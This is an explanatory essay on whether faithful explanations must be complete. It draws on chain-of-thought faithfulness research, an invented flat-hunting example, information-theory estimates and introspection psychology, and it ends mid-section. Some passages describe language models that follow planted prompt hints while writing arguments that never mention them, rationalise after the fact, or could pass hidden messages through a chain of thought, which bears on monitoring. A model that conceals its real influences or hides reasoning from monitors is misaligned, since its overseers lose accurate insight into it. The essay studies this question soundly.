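# Why a faithful explanation can leave out some of the causes of a decision

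## What makes an explanation faithful, and is that the same as complete?

People often have to explain their decisions, such as why they hired one applicant over another. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now explain their own answers too. A self-explanation is an account that a person or model gives of why it made its own decision. Self-explanations nearly always leave something out, and researchers disagree about whether that makes them inaccurate. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers treat "faithful" and "complete" as one requirement, while others keep them apart.

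*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing (NLP) and a common starting point, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a decision. A complete explanation names every factor that influenced the decision. The definition of "faithful" doesn't specify how much of the process an explanation has to contain, and this is disputed.

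### Ana's flat

Ana views four flats in one afternoon and rents the third. When a friend asks why, she says it is quiet and close to work. Both are true, and both influenced her choice. But the living room was also full of light. She had just seen a dark, damp flat, which made this one look better than it would have on its own. And the agent was friendly and did not hurry her.

An influence, or causal factor, is something that, if changed while everything else stayed the same, would have changed the decision or its probability. The light was an influence if Ana, shown the same flat with small windows, would have picked another or been less likely to sign. A case like this, which matches the actual one except for a stated change, is called a counterfactual. Nobody can rerun Ana's afternoon, so in real life neither she nor her friend could be sure what influenced her, but here the influences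 are stipulated as part of the example.

Her answer is incomplete because it names only two of the five influences. If she had added that the rent was low, without ever having compared rents, she would have named something that had no influence on her decision. She could also have named a real influence but misstated its importance. If the short walk to the office nearly settled the choice and the quiet was a small bonus, "mostly for the quiet" would mislead her friend about how much the quiet mattered.

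A heat map explains a model's output by scoring each word of a text for its importance to that output, and these scores can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg treat them as claims one can check, for instance by erasing the top-scoring words and seeing whether the output changes.

It helps to keep omission, false naming and wrong weighting apart because evidence of one is not evidence of another. Showing that the light swayed Ana does not show that the quiet didn't. (Whether omission is the worst of these faults is a separate argument.)

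A plausible explanation is one that convinces a listener, whether or not it reflects how the decision was made. "Quiet and close to work" is very plausible. "The flat before it was horrible" sounds like a poor reason to sign a lease, though it is also true. Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome. They also argued that people cannot rate faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality, since anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation.

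In a variation of the story, Ana makes up her mind within a minute of seeing the living room, and only on the bus home does she work out how close the flat is to her office. If she then gives the short walk as her reason, she is rationalising, which means finding reasons to support a decision already reached on other grounds. The walk is short, but it played no part in her choice. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) similarly describes post-hoc reasoning in language models as reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already guaranteed. It adds that there is no strong reason to believe such reasoning is faithful, because it doesn't change the answer.

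A person confabulates when they sincerely give a false or ungrounded explanation without knowing that it is one. Ana confabulates if she believes what she says about the walk. If she knows the real reason was the light, but mentions the walk because it sounds more sensible, she is rationalising knowingly. Her original answer was neither confabulation nor rationalisation, because the quiet and the distance did affect her decision.

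### Chain of thought and the forward pass

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. One run of the model's network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works towards its answer before giving it. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds up the sides to get 30 cm.

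The written steps help because a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation, and later passes can read the results of earlier ones. The chain of thought is therefore part of the computation, and readers also take it as the model's explanation of its own reasoning. But most of what happens inside a pass never appears as text, and the answer can depend directly on the question as well as on the written steps. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's actual reasoning.

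### How much a faithful explanation must contain

On the strictest definition, a faithful explanation states all the factors that caused the output and no others. Ana's answer fails this test, and so would one that listed all five influences and added the rent. Read literally, though, the definition does not cover how much each factor mattered, so Ana could meet it by naming all five, even if she put the agent's manner first and the short walk last.

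Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn completeness into a formal requirement. They write P for the prompt (the text that the model receives), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and they require three properties together:

- sufficiency: H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has read the chain, is low;
- completeness: I(P; A | C), the extra information that the prompt gives about the answer once one has read the chain, is close to zero;
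- necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so that altering the chain changes the answer.

This kind of completeness is weaker than it looks. I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C), which is zero when the chain determines the answer, so such a chain counts as complete whatever else it leaves out. In hint experiments, researchers slip a suggested answer into a question. A model that follows the hint might write a tidy argument for option B and close with "so the answer is B". A reader can then get the answer from the chain but learns nothing about the hint. The formula rules out information that reaches the answer without passing through the chain, but it doesn't require the chain to name every influence.

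Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They consider a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another, but it need not contain every internal computation. Completeness is one of their four conditions. The others are causal relevance (a step doesn't belong if negating it would leave the answer the same), causal dependence (the conclusion depends on the reasoning) and soundness (the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic). They call the four jointly necessary, but also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model may reason badly.

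When a model reaches its answer partly by a memorised shortcut but writes out only a longer, coherent route, they say the chain violates only completeness and call it lossy rather than false. That seems right only if the longer route contributed to the answer. Otherwise, the chain includes a false cause as well as omitting a real one. Whether Ana's answer is faithful on this definition depends on which causes count as "important", and the definition doesn't set a threshold. If the light made the difference in her choice, her answer is unfaithful. If the agent's manner had only a slight influence, she may leave it out.

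Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish faithfulness from completeness. A network computes in many places at once and a chain of thought is a single line of prose, so turning one into the other means selecting some details and losing others. They argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a factor may only be incomplete, and that it is unfaithful when it doesn't match the model's actual reasoning. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that leaving out a factor does not prove that one is unfaithful.

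*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI explanations. Leaving out secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true. A coarser account is also acceptable if it preserves the structure that mattered to the decision and signals that it is an approximation. Ana didn't signal this, but she could have by adding the word "mainly", as in "Mainly because it's quiet and close to work."

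Completeness still matters, because an accurate explanation can leave out things its listener needs to know. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists completeness and soundness as the two usual measures of an explanation's fidelity. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how software agents should explain themselves to the people who have to correct them, and found that completeness mattered more than soundness for how well users understood the agent.

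### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates the reasoning process, so by definition it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match the process. A researcher who looks for a counterexample to a method of explanation will therefore find one, and on a strict standard that is enough to reject the method. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for criteria for judging when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree of faithfulness might differ between models, tasks, or groups of inputs. They left the exact measure for others to work out.

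Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer one. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, a property known as simulatability. An observer, in practice another language model, sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

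NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an observer predicts correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is the gain of 0.09 divided by the maximum possible gain of 0.30, or 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues found scores from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, so explanations helped with every model but left predictions well short of perfect.

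Ana's answer would also fall somewhere in between. A friend who had heard it would know to rule out a noisy flat next time, but would wrongly expect her to accept a quiet, dark one. The drawback of this measure is that an explanation can predict decisions well without accurately describing how they were made. If the flats near Ana's office also happened to be the bright ones, "close to work" would predict her choices well even if she cared only about light.

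### nostalgebraist's argument

In a blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) argues informally for tolerating omissions. He objects that researchers want to know whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its conclusion, but since nobody knows how the model reached it, they test the easier question of whether the answer depends on anything besides the chain. He argues that neither property guarantees the other. On an easy question, the model may have the answer after one forward pass. The chain and the answer then both reflect that earlier computation, so the chain can be accurate although the answer doesn't depend on it. Conversely, an answer might depend wholly on the chain, but through a message hidden in its wording rather than through the visible argument. The easy-question case is a problem for any definition of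 faithfulness that includes necessity, as that of Jia and colleagues does.

His main argument is that there is no reason to expect complete explanations from language models when we don't expect them from people. A decision of any difficulty can depend on a huge number of factors. A person may have no conscious access to some of them, and the rest may take an extremely large number of words to write down. People know this about one another and accept explanations that leave factors out.

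If "expect" means "predict" here, the argument is descriptive: people's explanations omit influences, so nobody should be surprised when models' explanations do too. If it means "require", the argument is normative: models may omit influences because people may. The normative claim could fail even if the descriptive one is entirely right. Ana isn't to blame for omitting an influence she cannot report, but her friend still doesn't learn about it. People also don't accept omissions everywhere. Ana's friend has no claim to a full account of her afternoon, but someone whom a bank has refused a loan may well have a claim to the reasons.

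*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers the notices in which lenders give reasons for an adverse decision. It argues that the choice of a criterion for faithfulness must be justified by what the explanation is meant to explain, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of that disclosure. The fact that friends ordinarily tolerate omissions in each other's explanations doesn't settle any of these. For monitoring, the relevant standard may be lower than completeness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than whether they always contain all of it. METR thought its experiments suggested that they might contain enough.

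In the post, nostalgebraist does expect chains of thought to be unfaithful when training discourages a model from revealing its actual reasoning. He also later added a note calling his account of a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, one of the papers he had criticised, "incorrect/confused", though he thought the broad conclusions still stood. He had written that the chains of thought in that paper stayed roughly constant while the answers shifted with a bias in the prompt. In fact the chains changed too, because the models wrote new arguments for the biased answer without mentioning the bias.

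That correction matters more than the note suggests. Limited access and limited space can explain why someone leaves out a factor, but not why they make up an argument to fit the decision, which is closer to rationalisation. Anyone who defends this by comparison with people must also claim that people do it too and that their listeners are right to tolerate it. The post also lacks evidence for the descriptive half of the case. It contains no estimate of how many factors bear on a decision or how many words it would take to describe them, and it cites no research on what people can report about their own choices.

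## How much goes into a decision, and how much of it can words carry?

The example stipulated exactly five influences on Ana's choice of flat, but real events don't come with such a list. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1986) describes a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Had any one of these been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been far less likely. Each of them also has its own causes, which are causes of the crash too. The driver's recklessness, which goes back to his childhood, helped cause both his drinking and the state of his tyre. There are also intermediate events. The corner and the approaching car caused a swerve, the swerve helped cause a skid, and the skid made him brake. The crash's causal history even includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother,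 which hardly anyone would think to mention.

Lewis argues that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The whole truth about that history would be the whole explanation, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know it or convey it. On this view, every explanation people actually give is partial. An explanation also doesn't have to name a cause. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, they can learn from the answer "just coincidence" that there was no plot. Ana could likewise help her friend by saying "it wasn't the rent". Lewis allows that an explanation can be unsatisfactory because it is wrong, adds nothing to what the listener knows, or contains too little, but he doesn't say how much is enough.

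Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, compares actual explanations with an "ideal explanatory text." For a causal process, this text would describe every link in the network of causes that ends in the event, along with the mechanisms and laws behind them, at every level of detail. It could be infinitely long. An actual explanation is better the more of this text it lets a listener reconstruct, so explanations lie on a continuum. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" correctly gives one central feature but leaves out radioactive decay and the workings of the counter. Railton thinks scientists aim to be able to fill in any part of the text when asked, rather than to write all of it. By that standard, the brevity of Ana's answer matters less than whether she could answer her friend's next question.

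### How fast people speak and act

We can use information theory to put rough numbers on some of this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 adults reading aloud in 17 languages, from 15 texts whose content was similar across languages. They measured each person's syllables per second. From separate written material, they estimated how many bits a syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the same word. Multiplying the two gives bits per second. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less. The average information rate was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

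This figure is probably too high, because someone who hears "quiet and close to" can half guess that "work" comes next, and the method ignores most of that predictability. Zheng and Meister (2024) raise this objection in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and note that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge it. Zheng and Meister's own figure for spoken English is 13 bits a second, based on a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute, five characters a word, and about 1 bit per character, a 1951 estimate of how unpredictable English text is. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo, also about 13 bits a second, for speech at the level of words. "It's quiet and close to work" takes a little over two seconds to say, so it carries about 30 bits at the lower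 rate and 90 at the higher one.

Zheng and Meister's main claim is that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist hits ten keys a second, which at 1 bit per character is 10 bits a second. Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason for the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it with their eyes covered. One record holder took in the cube in roughly 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so that is 11.8 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that one way to think of the rate is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

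The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in an eye could transmit 1.6 billion, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Their estimate for the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, is lower, at 100 million bits a second or less. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a figure of about 10 million for the human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, and consider such estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten. All of these figures are still far above the rate of behaviour. If Ana spent fifteen minutes in the flat, one of her optic nerves could have carried up to 90 billion bits. Reading them out at 39 bits a second would take her about 73 years.

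### Objections to the 10-bit figure

The result depends on what counts as a different action. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, because that makes no difference to the typed text. If they measured every finger movement in microns, the rate would be much higher. They accept this, and say that we can tell which differences matter only once the task is defined. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, treats this rate as a rate of "task-relevant" information, meaning distinctions that change the outcome of the task.

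Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Unconscious perception is the more important objection for self-explanations, since perhaps a great deal of detail gets into the brain without a person being able to report it. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The range of angles shrank from 180 degrees to about 40, so even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, that amounted to only about 2 bits (log₂(180/40) ≈ 2). This may be a good reply about how much a brain stores as it develops, but it doesn't help much with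 a single decision, which very few bits can influence. "The last flat was dark" is one bit, and it could have changed Ana's choice without her realising.

These estimates show that nobody could give a full record of what reached their senses before a decision. They don't show that speech is too slow to describe the decision itself, since on Zheng and Meister's figures people speak about as fast as they act. They also don't measure how many things influenced the decision, because most of the 90 billion bits could have been different without affecting whether Ana signed the lease.

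The number of bits in a sentence also doesn't measure how much it explains. Railton warns against confusing the information in information theory, which depends on how statistically rare a signal is, with explanatory information, which is about something. A television test pattern can take up a lot of channel capacity while the viewer learns nothing from it. Xie and Alanwar describe words as entries in a codebook that speaker and listener share. "Quiet" takes Ana very few bits, and her friend fills in the rest from her own experience of quiet flats. But their codebooks don't match perfectly. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared theirs. Ana might mean that there is no traffic, while her friend imagines that there are no neighbours.

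### The same arithmetic for a language model

Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, is convenient for this calculation because its dimensions are public. It chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. Internally, it represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers of the network, and each layer updates it. If each number takes up 16 bits:

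- one token carries at most log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits;
- one vector takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits;
- the vectors from all 32 layers take 32 × 65,536 = 2,097,152 bits, or about 2.1 million.

The model would therefore need at least 123,000 tokens to write out the vectors behind a single token. Each of those tokens would require another forward pass, with another 2.1 million bits to report, so the model could never finish reporting on all its tokens. Ordinary text would need even more tokens, because a token carries 17 bits only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

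But 2.1 million bits is an upper bound on what these vectors can store, and they hold much less distinct information than that. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so one layer's vector largely repeats the previous one. Also, apart from small rounding differences between machines, the prompt and the model's fixed weights determine every number in the vectors. A prompt of 100 tokens carries at most 1,700 bits, and anyone with a copy of the model could recompute all 2.1 million from it. (The total covers only one token's position. The layers also draw on stored results for earlier tokens, but the prompt determines those too.)

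The total isn't the number of influences either. One hint in a prompt can alter thousands of the 4,096 numbers at once, and many of those numbers could change slightly without changing the answer. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition network that sorts pictures of 1.2 million bits into 1,000 categories, so it extracts about 10 bits from each picture. The size of the picture doesn't mean that each label had a million separate causes.

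### Why a list of influences has no natural end

A more direct way to count influences is to change one thing at a time and see whether the probability of the decision changes, but almost everything may change it a little. A language model computes the probability of its next token from numbers that every earlier token can affect. Replacing "Which is correct?" with "Which one is correct?", or a colon with a dash, will therefore usually shift the probability of an answer, even if only in the fourth decimal place. A list of everything that made any difference could include nearly every word and punctuation mark in the prompt. A similar list for Ana might include the smell of the stairwell and what she had for lunch.

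Any usable list therefore needs a threshold. Lewis includes one in his account of causes that work by chance, where the event would have been "very much less probable" without the cause, but he doesn't say how much less. Suppose Ana had an 80% chance of renting the flat as it was, 50% if the windows had been small, and 77% if the agent had been brusque. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the light is an influence, but with a threshold of 2 points the agent's manner is one too. The facts of the afternoon don't determine which threshold is correct. The same is true of the threshold for "important" factors in Barez and colleagues' definition.

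The result also depends on how one divides up the causes. Lewis remarks that the baldness of the tyre consists of the baldness of its inner and outer halves, and that there is no one right way to divide a causal history. If the flat's light came through six windows and each contributed 5 of the 30 points, "the light" would pass a threshold of 10 points but none of the windows would. Similarly, twelve details worth 2 points each would all fall below the threshold, although together they could matter almost as much as the light. An explanation that named every cause above the threshold could therefore still leave out much of what influenced the decision.

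Some influences count against the decision a person or model makes. In an example of Railton's, someone sprays milkweed with a herbicide that cuts a plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one plant survives anyway. Railton thinks the spraying belongs in the explanation of its survival, though he would hesitate to call it a cause. If Ana's flat had been on the fifth floor with no lift, a complete list of influences on her decision would include the stairs, because they would have made her less likely to take it. But the friend who asked why she took it probably wouldn't expect to hear about them.

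### Does a large state make a short explanation poor?

A short explanation can be a good one even when a lot goes into a decision. Suppose a bank's computer refuses every applicant with an income below £30,000 and accepts everyone else. The computer's memory holds billions of bits, but an applicant who is told "we refuse anyone who earns less than £30,000" knows exactly how it decides, because almost nothing else in the memory affects the decision.

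The decision also contains little information. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a choice among four, like Ana's, is two. Her sentence carries roughly thirty bits, which is enough to pick out one rule from about a billion. The rule "Take the first flat that is quiet and within twenty minutes of the office" might reproduce most of her choices, and there is evidence that people often rely on only a few attributes when they choose. For some decisions by AI models, researchers can find short rules that guarantee the output.

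A decision can have a very long list of influences and still follow a short rule. Take a program that reads a string of a million ones and zeros and outputs "yes" if the number of ones is odd. Changing any digit reverses the output, so all million digits count as influences, wherever the threshold for influence is set. One sentence describes the program's behaviour exactly, even though a list of its influences would be too long to be useful.

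Other rules are too long to state. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a flat can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or about a million. If someone's choices followed no pattern across these combinations, describing them would take about a million bits, which is more than seven hours of speech at 39 bits a second. Most mathematically possible rules are like this, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. The rules behind real decisions may be simpler, since neither people nor trained models pick their rules at random. We can't work out how compressible their decisions are from the size of the brain or the network. The modest scores that Mayne and colleagues found for models' explanations are more relevant evidence, but we can't tell from them whether the missing information was impossible to put into words or the models just didn't mention it.

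A rule has to reproduce someone's choices across many cases before it is evidence of how they decide. It is easy to find a rule that fits a single choice. For example, "Always take the third flat" fits the choice Ana made that afternoon.

Lack of space is also a weak excuse for leaving out any particular influence. "The flat before it was horrible" is six words, and a model that followed a hint could write "the question suggested B" in a few tokens. If Ana had room to mention the dark flat and didn't, she may have thought it wasn't worth saying, or she may not have known it affected her.

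## Which influences on their own choices can people report?

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental processes that doesn't come from observing one's behaviour. Psychologists have argued for half a century over how much of it people have when they make choices.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave the best-known sceptical answer in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), a study of how people explain choices they never made, calls their paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies.

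### The stockings and other experiments

In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have affected them, almost everyone denied it. Another 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

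In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had. But for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of people who did was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

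People also named influences that had made no difference. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the extract's impact.

Some students even got cause and effect the wrong way round. They watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, but whose accent, mannerisms and appearance were essentially the same in both versions. Those who saw the cold version mostly found these features irritating and said the features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating.

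These experiments don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. They admitted that they were no better than their participants at guessing what would have an effect, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. If the word pairs in the detergent experiment raised an answer's frequency from 10% to 20%, for example, about half of the people who gave it would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation.

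### Shared theories of what causes behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by judging which causes would plausibly produce a response of that kind, not by remembering how it came about. They base these judgments on theories from their culture, on patterns they have noticed, or simply on which things seem to belong together. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

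A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier fits this account. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that his hint had helped. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped. The twirled weight looks more like the solution, so it seems a more plausible source of the idea.

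On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real causes are noticeable and plausible, and wrong when they aren't. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly blind to what they called the mechanics of judgement, such as the order and position in which people see things, and the contrast with whatever came just before. The contrast between Ana's flat and the dark one she saw before it is an example. The quiet and the short walk, however, are reasons anyone might guess.

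A correct explanation therefore isn't enough to show introspective access, so Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. If observers who know only the general situation can explain a judgement just as well as the people who made it, there is no need to assume that those people have special knowledge of it.

They described an unpublished experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. Five facts varied from reader to reader: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers, who hadn't read the application, said how facts like these would affect such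 judgements. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the facts' actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

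The readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgements, both groups did badly and made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson explained this by saying that our culture has clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence, but not about what makes someone likeable.

### Smith and Miller's reply

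In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The observer test seems to answer part of this objection, since the thesis would be weakened if people explained their own choices better than observers did. But Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people might beat observers by knowing private facts, such as what they were paying attention to or what they intended. They classed these facts as mental content, not processes. Without a clear line between the two, it is hard to say what result would have proved the thesis wrong.

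Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their mental processes. One weakness is that every correlation in the table compares group averages. If the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly even though the average effect would be zero. Each correlation also covers only five facts, so it is very imprecise. By the usual approximation, a value of −0.31 from five points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.8.

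Participants may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, or what makes them look sensible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up once one allows for this. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that people in the stockings experiment might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

### Did position influence the choice of stockings?

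Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set out four requirements for a good test of awareness:

- reliability: things that don't affect the decision, such as the wish to look good, shouldn't affect the report either;
- relevance: the questions should be about information that people actually used in the decision;
- immediacy: people should report during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards;
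- sensitivity: the test should give people the best chance to remember, for instance by showing them the same cues again.

Newell and Shanks thought the stockings experiment failed on relevance. Shoppers usually look from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that the shoppers in their experiment did so. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it was worse. Since all the pairs were identical, the shopper would end up with the last one. This decision rule involves only quality, so "quality" is a correct answer to the interviewer's question. Position matters only because it determines the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compared this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and chooses the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her. They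 argued that Nisbett and Wilson could have shown an unconscious influence only by asking shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence and finding that they denied it.

This is a good defence of the shoppers' answers, but it doesn't show that position had no influence. Many people would have chosen a different pair if the interviewer had put the same four pairs in a different order, so position was an influence in the counterfactual sense, whether or not anyone thought about it. The shoppers were right to deny its influence if they took the question to mean "did you consider position?", but wrong if it meant "would you have chosen differently if we had rearranged the pairs?" Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar mechanism, a habit of shopping around before settling on anything.

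Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three people who each say they chose the pair of stockings on the right because it was the brightest. Sylvia sees it as the brightest and chooses it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chooses it because of its position but sincerely gives brightness as the cause, which is confabulation. Swati also chooses it because of its position, but she takes "why?" as a request for a good reason to choose it, so she isn't trying to describe the cause. Bortolotti considers Roberto's case the most plausible, but we can't tell from the shoppers' answers alone which of the three they resembled. Newell and Shanks's shopper is closest to Sylvia. Bortolotti points out that even Sylvia may not realise she would have believed something different if the stockings had been in another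 order.

Newell and Shanks concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision-making they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that such evidence depends on how well awareness is measured, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated it. They also argued that, given how the mind is organised, people's reports of their decisions should sometimes fail to match how they made them. In response, Shanks and Newell rejected the assumption that all decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise.

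### When thinking aloud is reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) asked which reports are reliable, rather than whether people have introspective access in general. They concluded that people who think aloud during a task can reliably report what is in short-term memory, which holds what they are attending to at the moment. People can say this information directly if it is already in words, but they have to describe an image first. Ericsson and Simon argued that neither changes how people do the task, as long as nobody asks them for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to.

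People can't remember what they never attended to, so if an experimenter asks about it, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon gave this explanation for the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found. A shopper who never thought about the order of the stockings can only infer whether it mattered, much as an observer would. Asking people for their motives often has the same result, because they may never have attended to their reasons.

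The timing and wording of the question also matter. After a long series of trials, people remember little about any one of them, and steps they have repeated many times become automatic and leave less to report. If the experimenter then asks "How did you do these tasks?", people may remember a general procedure they followed throughout, or they may piece one together from what they recall. Ericsson and Simon gave more weight to specific reports. People might say that they used subgoals to solve a problem without remembering any, but if they immediately name a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, they probably do remember it.

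Thinking aloud can show that something was on a person's mind, but not how much it affected the decision. If Ana had talked into a recorder during the viewings, she might have said "this is so much brighter than the last one", but the recording wouldn't show whether she would have signed the lease without that comparison.

### Comparing stated and inferred weights

Researchers can vary several factors across many decisions by the same person and use statistics to infer how much weight the person gave each factor. They can then compare these weights with the ones the person reports.

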